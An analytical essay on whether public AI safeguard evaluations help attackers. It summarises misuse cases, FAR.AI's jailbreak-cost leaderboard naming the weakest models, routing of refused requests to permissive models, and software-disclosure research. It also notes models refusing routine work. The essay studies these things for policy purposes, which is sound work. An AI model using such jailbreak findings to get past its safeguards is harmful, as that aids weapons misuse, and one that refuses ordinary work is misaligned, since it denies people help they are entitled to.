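A developer can see what people asked its models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical, so they can't show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing.

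According to the report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as 35 cases of misuse. The figure also can't show a change over time, because there is no earlier or later month to compare it with.

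The individual cases provide more evidence about how people choose models. One involved a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of these virologists had links to military institutions. The platform's developer found that Claude refused some of their requests, and set up the platform to send such requests to other companies' models with more permissive safeguards. Before deploying the change, the developer ran a test that failed if any of these requests reached Claude. This was in effect a private safeguard evaluation. A published table of refusal rates might have helped the developer decide which other models to try, but the developer could find out without one.

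An AI company that wanted to train its own model on Claude's hidden reasoning tried to extract it with more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. Attackers with money and staff can evidently measure safeguards themselves, and their measurements will be more recent than those in a system card.

Several attackers used public material. Two of the groups worked with publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which AI agents can use to carry out the steps of a network attack. A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect reports of software flaws from HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit them for rewards, to scout particular targets. A China-based defence intelligence writer asked Claude about a microwave weapon that had become public only days earlier,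 which looks like a straightforward effect of publicity.

These people read technical publications, so some of them plausibly read AI evaluations too. But the first two cases involved working code and descriptions of specific flaws, which an attacker could use directly, unlike a benchmark score. The microwave case is closer to publishing a score, because the publication supplied only a subject to investigate.

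Anthropic draws a much more alarming general conclusion than Hughes and colleagues do. It reports that single operators now run campaigns that would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier, whereas the forum study found no major change in hacking up to mid-2026. Both can be right, since Anthropic selected its most striking cases and the forum researchers studied people who chat in public. Together they suggest that the people who could gain from a public check are those of intermediate skill, who correspond to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. The most capable attackers can test models themselves, and many forum members rely on the press but struggle to apply what they read. Anthropic's report contains some likely examples of people in between. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, and one French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen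 access to Claude, got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations.

Anthropic's records don't include people who read that Claude refuses most dangerous requests and therefore go straight to another model, which is an important gap for this question. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work, although it admits several failures, including one in which Claude refused to help a Chinese security service and then complied when asked again.

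### The publicity about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Attackers normally learn what a model can do at about the time they get access to it, but here they heard about the capability and could not buy the model. Any change in their behaviour would have had to come from the publicity, or from what the selected organisations did with the model.

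Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos models up to August 2026. This is very weak evidence that attackers weren't interested in the models, because hardly any attackers could have used them. Attempts to get access would be better evidence of interest, and Anthropic describes one group that tried seriously. Its Russian-speaking members had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms for money. They then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that had not yet been released, all of which failed.

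Anthropic doesn't name the model or say why the group wanted it. The publicity about Mythos may have attracted them, but they could equally have wanted something to sell. Stolen access to AI models has an established market, and an unreleased model would presumably sell for a good price whether or not anyone had published its test scores.

A second incident certainly involved Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April. But the contractors may have heard of the model through their work, and using a model without permission is not the same as using it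 to do harm.

Attackers who could not get Mythos might also have concluded that AI was now good at hacking and tried harder with the models they had. Discussion of Claude on the forums rose rapidly in early 2026, but according to Hughes and colleagues, its mass adoption there began in January, three months before the announcement and at about the time legitimate programmers were taking it up too. A comparison of late 2025 with the summer of 2026 would therefore show a clear increase that could easily be mistaken for an effect of the announcement.

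### How large a rise would be visible

A developer could start to test whether publication increases misuse by counting cases before and after. How useful the comparison is depends on the number of cases. Suppose that a developer flags 35 cases of misuse a month, and that a publication raises the true rate by 30%, to 45.5. These figures are illustrative, with 35 chosen for convenience to match the size of Anthropic's sweep, and the calculation assumes that cases occur independently.

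Monthly counts vary by chance even when nothing has changed. For independent events, the typical size of this variation is the square root of the expected count, and for the difference between two counts it is the square root of their sum:

standard error = √(expected cases before + expected cases after)

With one month on each side, the expected difference is 10.5 cases and the standard error is √(35 + 45.5), or about 9. The difference is therefore just over one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. With six months on each side, the expected difference is 63 and the standard error is about 22, so the difference is nearly three standard errors. The longer period helps because the difference grows in proportion to time, while the standard error grows only with the square root of time.

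| Months on each side | Expected cases before and after | Expected difference | Standard error | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 and 45.5 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 21% |
| 3 | 105 and 136.5 | 31.5 | 15.5 | 53% |
| 6 | 210 and 273 | 63 | 22.0 | 82% |

By the same arithmetic, an unchanged count would not rule out an increase in misuse. If a developer counted 35 cases in the month before publication and 35 in the month after, the true rate could still have risen by nearly half. If the counts were identical for the six months before and the six months after, it could still have risen by about a fifth.

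Real cases are seldom independent. Anthropic found one account reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one campaign that used thousands of fraudulent accounts. If cases typically arrive in groups of four, the standard error doubles. The six-month difference of 63 then has a standard error of about 44, so the developer could no longer distinguish it from chance.

This method hardly works for the most serious kinds of misuse. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year worldwide to build a biological weapon with the help of AI, and publication raises this by 30%. It would take about 51 years of observation before publication and another 51 after it for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The absence of a visible rise in such attempts should therefore not reassure anyone, because we wouldn't expect to see one even if publication does increase them.

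The counts may also be unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick out threads about coding or hacking with AI, about 80% of its picks were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. A developer that improves its detection will also flag more cases even if misuse hasn't increased. Using prices as a measure avoids this problem. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices criminals charge for images from jailbroken models could indicate how well safeguards are working. If publishing a safeguard failure made a model easier to misuse, those prices should fall, though a drop in demand would have the same effect.

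### Separating publication from release

Even a clear rise in misuse would not show that publication caused it, because results often come out on the day the model is released. The developer may also add new safeguards and detectors that day, which changes how many cases it catches. In the forum data, discussion of ChatGPT surged after its release, and discussion of Gemini rose after Google released version 1.5. Hughes and colleagues also cite a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT came out. A system card published on the same day as either release would appear to have caused the increases that followed.

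A longer period of observation makes this problem worse. Six months on each side of publication may be enough to detect a 30% rise, but developers will release several more models in that year, and each release could change the count.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare models that a publication names with similar models that it doesn't. Anything that affects all models, such as a general growth in AI use, should cancel out. An opportunity for this comparison came in July 2026, when Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models on roughly 2,500 prompts drawn from real cases. Ingram reports that the organisation found Claude and Falcon3 to be the safest, and two versions of Mistral's models to be among the weakest. If attackers used the results to choose models, misuse of the Mistral models should have grown faster afterwards than misuse of models with unremarkable results.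 The comparison would be less convincing if attackers had already found the weak models by trial and error, because misuse of those models might have been growing faster anyway.

The comparison could also make it look as if misuse had increased when users had only switched models. Suppose that two models each have 100 cases of misuse, and that both would rise to 135 in the following months if nobody published anything. If a report then names the first model as weakly guarded and 15 cases move to it from the second, the first will have 150 cases and the second 120. The comparison would show a gap of 30, but total misuse would be 270 with or without the report. Anthropic's virology case shows that users do move between companies' models in this way. Such a move could still matter if the weaker safeguards let more attempts succeed, even though the number of attempts stayed the same.

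Determining whether misuse has grown or only moved between developers would require counts from many developers at once. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who spoke to the Washington Examiner, has proposed a centre where government officials and AI companies could share such information. The centre would also evaluate models in secret, partly to keep public disclosure from inadvertently helping adversaries. It could use the pooled records to check whether disclosure does help them, but it would still miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

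Staggered publication would give stronger evidence. Evaluators with results for 20 models already on the market could choose ten reports by lot to publish immediately and hold back the other ten for six months. Publication would then not coincide with a model's release, and the random choice should make the two groups otherwise alike. If each model has 35 flagged cases a month, a 30% rise across the ten published models would mean 105 extra cases in the first month, with a standard error of about 28, so one month would be enough to detect the rise. Attackers might still move from one group of models to the other, and defenders would have to wait six months for ten of the reports. That delay would be hard to justify if one of those reports described a serious failure that the developer did not know about.

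OpenAI did something superficially similar with GPT-2 in 2019. It described the full model in February but released only a small version, then released larger ones in stages, ending with the full model in November. It watched for misuse during that time and reported finding no strong evidence of any. But OpenAI staggered only access to the model. It had already published what the model could do, and with no comparison group it could not have learned whether the February announcement made people more or less inclined to misuse such tools. GPT-2 was also far less useful to an attacker than any current model.

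An easier approach would be to look for direct evidence that attackers had read the published results. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses its forum collection to academic researchers, who could search posts from the weeks after each publication for the names of benchmarks and testing institutes. Developers could check whether the users they ban had asked about a published evaluation, or pasted in part of one, before they began to misuse a model. A mention would prove only that somebody had read the result. If the same person then switched to the model that the report described as weakly guarded, that would be the first direct sign that a public check had influenced an attacker's choice.

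## Judging public rankings of model safeguards

A ranking of safeguards is probably the public check most useful to an attacker choosing a model, because it shows which models are easiest to misuse. It also embarrasses the companies that make those models, which could lead them to repair the safeguards. FAR.AI's ranking of July 29, 2026 has enough detail for readers to estimate how much an attacker could gain from it.

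### How FAR.AI ranked four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The team ran every attack on all four models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

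An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five fields. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's attacks added 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models where the search found none, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. One may well exist. Even if three in every 1,000 random attacks worked, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tries.

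The two averages are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so ten minor variants of one trick count as ten finds. Timm and colleagues also made a stricter estimate for an attacker who needs one reliable jailbreak in a particular field:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
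| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Changing the method changes the estimated costs a good deal but not the models' ranking. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a simple average cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok, while the stricter estimate is $206.

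In biology, no attack passed the 75% threshold on any of the four models, but grading errors make this result less certain. Automated graders decided whether each attack had worked, and when people checked 600 of the answers, the graders had missed about a quarter of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67%. Grading errors can't fully explain the result, though, because ten attacks did pass the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3.

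The prices are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful, and did not check whether the answers were correct or would give anyone uplift. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, one study found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of answers by up to 92%, but newer research finds almost no loss in the latest models.

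### How far other rankings agree

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers far more models, with 54 in its tests of chemical and biological safeguards. Gray Swan takes many of the attacks from public competitions. Each score is the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

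The difference between these models matters less to an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who asked for biological help 20 times would succeed at least once about 45% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica reports that the tracker found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Still, one successful attempt is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, because it may yield an answer to only one question.

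Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, tested 27 chatbots in July 2026 using single questions and no jailbreaks. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of responses, the chatbot opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Adding a stated research purpose to the same request raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

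This test comes closer to measuring uplift than FAR.AI's does. *Guardrails Under Test*, a longer account of the pilot, explains that the testers had software run equivalent web searches and graded the difference. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. But nobody tried to use the answers, so the test does not show how much further anyone would have got with them.

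A second edition in October ranked 134 models on 627 questions. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that only two passed, both made by Anthropic. Three in five failed outright, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. One complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model, so a model could fail even if no jailbreak worked on it reliably.

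Commercial rankings only partly agree with these. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in August. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* lists Grok as the most jailbroken family of models over six months, but its riskiest single model is GPT-5.4, against which 36% of the site's attacks succeeded. Two Anthropic families, Haiku and Sonnet, are third and fourth most jailbroken. An attacker could therefore choose a different model depending on the list, and would be wrong to assume that every model from a high-ranking company is hard to misuse.

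Rankings also go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes refusal scores that change from one day to the next as companies adjust their safeguards. By December, all four companies in FAR.AI's July results had released newer models.

### What the ranking would save an attacker

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's case for publishing depends on the idea that an attacker who is refused by one model will try others, and eventually give up, get caught or find one weak enough to break. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends on the weakest models attackers can access. By the same reasoning, a list of the weakest models helps attackers by shortening their search.

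Some evidence suggests that people search this way. Former members of Boko Haram described using many chatbots, and the virology platform that Anthropic investigated sent refused requests to other companies' models. *BioCalibrate*, a proposal for testing biological safeguards, cites a laboratory study in which participants switched models when one refused.

FAR.AI's averages give a rough idea of how much money the ranking saves. Suppose that an attacker has the right tools, tries the four models in random order and gives up on each after spending $300. The attacker meets a weak model first half of the time, wastes $300 on one strong model a third of the time, and wastes $600 on both strong models the remaining sixth of the time. On average that is two-thirds of a strong model, or $200. The first weak model is equally likely to be Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so:

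expected cost = (2/3 × $300) + ($58 + $278) ÷ 2 = $200 + $168 = $368

An attacker who has seen the ranking goes straight to Grok and spends $58, which saves $310.

This calculation assumes that attackers break each weak model's safeguards at exactly the average cost. In practice, the cost would depend on luck. If every dollar spent had the same chance of success, about a third of attackers would reach their $300 limit on Gemini without succeeding. Allowing for this hardly changes the result. The expected cost would be about $366 without the ranking and $60 with it.

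The attacker's strategy matters more. An attacker without the ranking who spent a few dollars on each model in turn, instead of $300 on one before starting the next, would find a jailbreak after about $192 on average, so the ranking would save only about $130. An attacker who wanted help with biology would save nothing, since FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in that field for any of the four models.

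### When bans and discouragement matter more

A cost of $310 would stop few serious attackers. Even al-Qaeda's failed biological programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Avoiding failed attempts may help an attacker more than saving $310, because each failed attempt gives a company a chance to notice the attacker and gives the attacker a reason to stop.

A ban is usually easy to get around. Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account because resellers supply them. Boko Haram's members also changed accounts when a provider blocked one. For people who can replace a blocked account, a public ranking of safeguards saves some inconvenience.

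A public ranking could be much more useful to a lone attacker who uses a personal account and whom a company might report to the police. Suppose that each strong model such a person tries and abandons carries a 20% chance of arrest. Trying the models in random order would then carry a 13% chance of arrest before the attacker reached a weak one. Going straight to Grok would avoid that risk, but not the risk of detection by xAI, which says it monitors sessions and users for patterns of misuse. FAR.AI measured whether models answered, not what would have happened to the accounts afterwards, so a company whose model answers readily may still investigate.

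A ranking could also help attackers who would give up after trying one model. If they choose at random, they have a 50% chance of picking one of the two weak ones. With the ranking, that chance rises to 100%. The ranking saves determined attackers effort, but for these less persistent ones it could make the difference between success and failure.

However, a half-hearted attacker is also unlikely to have a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found that all the models refused almost every request made without one, so an attacker who simply typed a question into Grok would probably be refused. FAR.AI kept operational details out of its public report, so this attacker could learn from it which model has weak safeguards but not how to get past them. The ranking is most useful to someone who can assemble jailbreaks but has not yet compared the models, which again suggests an attacker of intermediate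 skill.

Tech Against Terrorism's results are different because its researchers used plain questions that anyone could type. A reader could learn from the results which chatbots answered those questions, and then ask them. But, like Boko Haram's AI teams, that reader could also find this out by trial and error, or from friends. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes supporters of extremist groups who share prompts and conversation links, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

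Grok's reputation was also public long before FAR.AI's test. VentureBeat's *With little urging, Grok will detail how to make bombs, concoct drugs* reported on a 2024 comparison of seven companies' chatbots by the security firm Adversa, in which Grok did worst, closely followed by Mistral's chatbot. Many attackers would therefore have known the main finding without FAR.AI's test, which added a measurement of how large the gap had become and a breakdown by field.

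### Whether the pressure works

The argument for naming weak models is that their makers will repair them sooner. How much sooner they would have to do so to offset the added misuse depends on how many attackers use the ranking. Suppose ten people a month try to misuse the four models, and all ten can break a weak one. Half keep trying models until they succeed, and half stop after one model. An average of 7.5 succeed each month without a ranking, and all ten succeed if every attacker reads it.

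Suppose also that without the ranking, developers would repair both weak models after a year, and 90 attackers would succeed before then. With the ranking, 90 would succeed in nine months, so publication would reduce the total only if it brought the repairs forward by more than three months. If only a fifth of attackers read the ranking, eight would succeed each month, and repairs about three weeks early would be enough. Judging by these invented numbers, even modest pressure to repair models could justify a ranking that few attackers read.

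But both companies would have to act. If only xAI fixed its model, attackers could switch to Gemini, which would cost them $278 instead of $58. The higher cost might deter a few, but the rest would still succeed.

The evidence that companies respond to public rankings is weak. In biology, the number of universal jailbreaks among the red-teamer's attacks fell from ten against Grok 4.3 to none against Grok 4.5, but both versions existed before the ranking, so it cannot explain the improvement. In the other four fields, about as many attacks or more succeeded against Grok 4.5. Gleave thinks that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and because dangerous requests are easier to tell from legitimate ones in that field.

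About five weeks after the ranking, xAI announced results for a new model, Grok 4.6. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes a test by the biology software company LatchBio, in which some tasks looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. No other model scored above 50% on both. xAI reports substantial gains over Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3.

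This may be real progress, since LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that the models of four leading companies, including xAI, had tended to refuse routine questions more often than hazardous ones. But it is weak evidence that xAI was responding to FAR.AI. The announcement does not mention the ranking, and biology was the one field where Grok 4.5's safeguards had already held up. The announcement gives no results for chemical weapons, explosives or cyberattacks, where FAR.AI had found the problems.

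Google's later scores do not settle the matter either. In November, Gemini 4 Neon did worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests, so Google had not caught up. It is impossible to tell whether its safeguards had improved since July, because Gray Swan used different attacks from FAR.AI and reported a different kind of score.

An earlier FAR.AI comparison tested, in August 2025 and again later, how readily models would try to persuade people to accept extreme views or commit crimes. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that by the second test GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. If publicity had an effect, it did not reach every company. Grok and Mistral still did badly two years after Adversa placed them last. Grok was the weakest model in FAR.AI's test, and the bottom group in Tech Against Terrorism's July test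 consisted of two Mistral models and copies of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Both companies' models might have been weaker still without the bad publicity, but it was clearly not enough to lift them from the bottom of the rankings.

Large improvements can also happen without a public ranking. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI's Xander Davies described models whose jailbreak time had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. He gave the range across companies without naming them, so attackers could not tell which companies' models were easier to jailbreak, but neither could customers.

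Private reports do not always work, though. Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution that some developers treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while others reply that fixing it is not on their roadmap. Developers who reply this way may need pressure from customers, who can apply it only if they know which models are weak. In The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism recommends publishing which models do well and which do not, and argues that informed buyers get companies to act faster than rules do. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum standard a condition of buying a model.

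Buyers may also press companies to make their models refuse less. Most buyers never ask for a weapon, but they notice when a model refuses legitimate work, which xAI considers as serious a risk as helping an attacker. A ranking based on refusals alone would reward a model that refused everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* tries to avoid this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one and publishing how often a model refuses the harmless version. That gives companies less reason to improve their rank by making models refuse harmless requests, and buyers more reason to trust the result.

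### Models that anyone can download

Pressure on the makers of hosted models can do little to stop an attacker who has a good enough open-weight model. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark.

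An attacker who can run GLM-5.2 benefits from a ranking of hosted models only if those few months of extra capability matter. Gleave expects misuse to move to open-weight models if all American developers adopt the best safeguards. That shift would limit what even a very successful ranking could achieve, though attackers would still lose access to the most capable models.

A high rank for an open-weight model can also be misleading. In Tech Against Terrorism's October test, open-weight models with intact safeguards scored about as well as hosted ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, but a copy with its safeguards removed scored about 3. All 13 such copies in the test failed. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, and it left these models out of its first ranking while it worked out a fair standard for them.

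People who lack the skill to strip a model's safeguards can easily find a copy that someone else has stripped. CBS News reports that in late September Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. One self-described Nazi turned a stripped model into a chatbot and sold it for $14.88, about a quarter of the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Attackers learn very little from a test that finds stripped models dangerous, compared with what they can learn from this kind of advertising.

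Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure, before release, how hard it is to strip the safeguards from each open-weight model, and to publish the results. A developer that got a bad result could withhold the model or train it differently. After release, the same result would show attackers which model to strip. Hosting sites could still act on it, and The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants them to remove stripped copies from search and recommendations and to verify the identity of anyone who requests one.

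## Comparing with the disclosure of software flaws

Software security has much better data than AI on what attackers do after a weakness becomes public. Researchers have used decoy computers, antivirus programs and sensors on company networks to record attacks on thousands of flaws with known publication dates. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of this field apply to AI, but it is still the best source of evidence on how attackers respond to disclosure.

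### From discovery to repair

A software flaw begins as a programming mistake that testing missed. Ideally, a researcher finds it and reports it privately to the software's maker, known as the vendor. The vendor releases a patch with a public notice that identifies the flaw by a number called a CVE. Attackers can still exploit the flaw on any computer whose owner has not installed the patch. This process is called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever can fix the flaw learns of it first, and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed delay.

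Under full disclosure, the researcher tells everyone about the flaw at once, even if no patch exists. Its supporters argue that vendors are slow to fix flaws that nobody else knows about.

Attackers may learn of the flaw at any point in this sequence. They may find it before anyone reports it and use it in a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that is not yet public. They may also learn of it by reading the notice or by studying the patch to see what it repairs.

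### What attackers did after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks with 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users. They recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and looked for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws became public or received patches during the study, so they could compare attacks on the same flaw before and after those events.

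On average, publishing a secret flaw was associated with about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for a published flaw with another 0.17. Attackers seem to have learned from the patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days after when the notice and patch came out together. However, when Arora and colleagues allowed for the time since publication, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks.

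A simpler comparison in the same paper estimates the effect of publication at 0.74 attacks a day, but it appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, and the calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect to about 0.25. The data are also limited, since only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots count attempts that would fail against a patched computer, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

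Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found far larger increases in attacks after disclosure. They searched the security company Symantec's records from 11 million real computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public, and found 18 such flaws. Before disclosure, attackers had used these flaws for an average of 312 days, mostly against few targets (15 of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the monitored computers). After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

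Part of that rise may come from the method, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. They also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret. But even a much smaller rise would make it difficult to choose whether to disclose. While these flaws were secret, a few attackers had about ten months to use them against chosen targets with almost no risk of detection. Publication ended that advantage but let many more attackers use the flaws.

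Two further studies compared ways of disclosing flaws, using 2.4 billion alerts from systems that detect intrusions on company networks. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) studied companies that buy flaws from researchers and pass them privately to vendors. Of 13,249 flaws, 345 had gone through such a market. Attackers were just as likely to exploit these flaws eventually as the others, but they started later and made fewer attempts. In a later analysis, the same researchers found that the likelihood of exploitation was lower too. Some of the difference may be due to the flaws themselves, since many of those disclosed in other ways were discovered only because attackers were already using them.

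*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the vendor or security companies hear first. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, especially when many other flaws were coming out and defenders were busy, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In an LSE Business Review article, Mitra and Ransbotham explain that attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They take this as a sign that defenders had protected themselves earlier, and caution against concluding that limited disclosure is better.

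### How disclosure can raise attacks and lower harm

Publication can increase the number of attacks per day and still reduce the total, because it also hurries the vendor. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant over time, the average wait for a patch falls to about 40% of what it would have been. The total then depends on both changes:

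attacks before the patch = attacks per day × days until the patch

Suppose that a secret flaw attracts 10 attacks a day and the vendor would take 100 days to patch it, for a total of 1,000 attacks. If publication doubles the attacks to 20 a day and shortens the wait to 40 days, the total falls to 800. If publication triples the attacks instead, the total rises to 1,200. The total stays at 1,000 if publication multiplies the daily attacks by 2.5. The increases that Bilge and Dumitras measured range from just below that factor to far above it, so on these assumptions, full disclosure without a patch would have led to many more attacks on some of the flaws they studied.

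Coordinated disclosure aims to speed up patches without causing extra attacks. A vendor that expects a researcher to publish in three months has a reason to hurry, and nothing is published for attackers to use in the meantime. Bilge and Dumitras note that vendors prioritise flaws that are about to become public. But attackers may hurry too. In 2011, the group that broke into the security company RSA sent its malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

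A patch protects only those who install it. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32. Attackers often need less time. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, 42% of the flaws that attackers used had an exploit in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

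### How AI has changed the timing

Recent figures for how quickly attackers exploit software flaws differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the figures for earlier years. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses records from the security company VulnCheck. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports results from the Zero Day Clock website.

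| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Median time from public notice to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Average time from discovery to exploitation | Nearly a year (2021) | Just over a day (2026) |

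Mandiant's negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, a week before there was a patch. Attackers who start that early usually did not learn of the flaw from the patch or its accompanying notice. The Zero Day Clock includes only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so a flaw disclosed this autumn can appear in it only if they exploited it quickly. Exploitation in 2026 therefore looks faster now than it will once later exploits are included.

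VulnCheck's records show no general rush to exploit new flaws. About 200 flaws had a known exploit within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier years, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. That share fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

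Google's figures are less reassuring. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the eight months to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Attackers still exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. They suggest that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and notices, but do not claim to have shown this.

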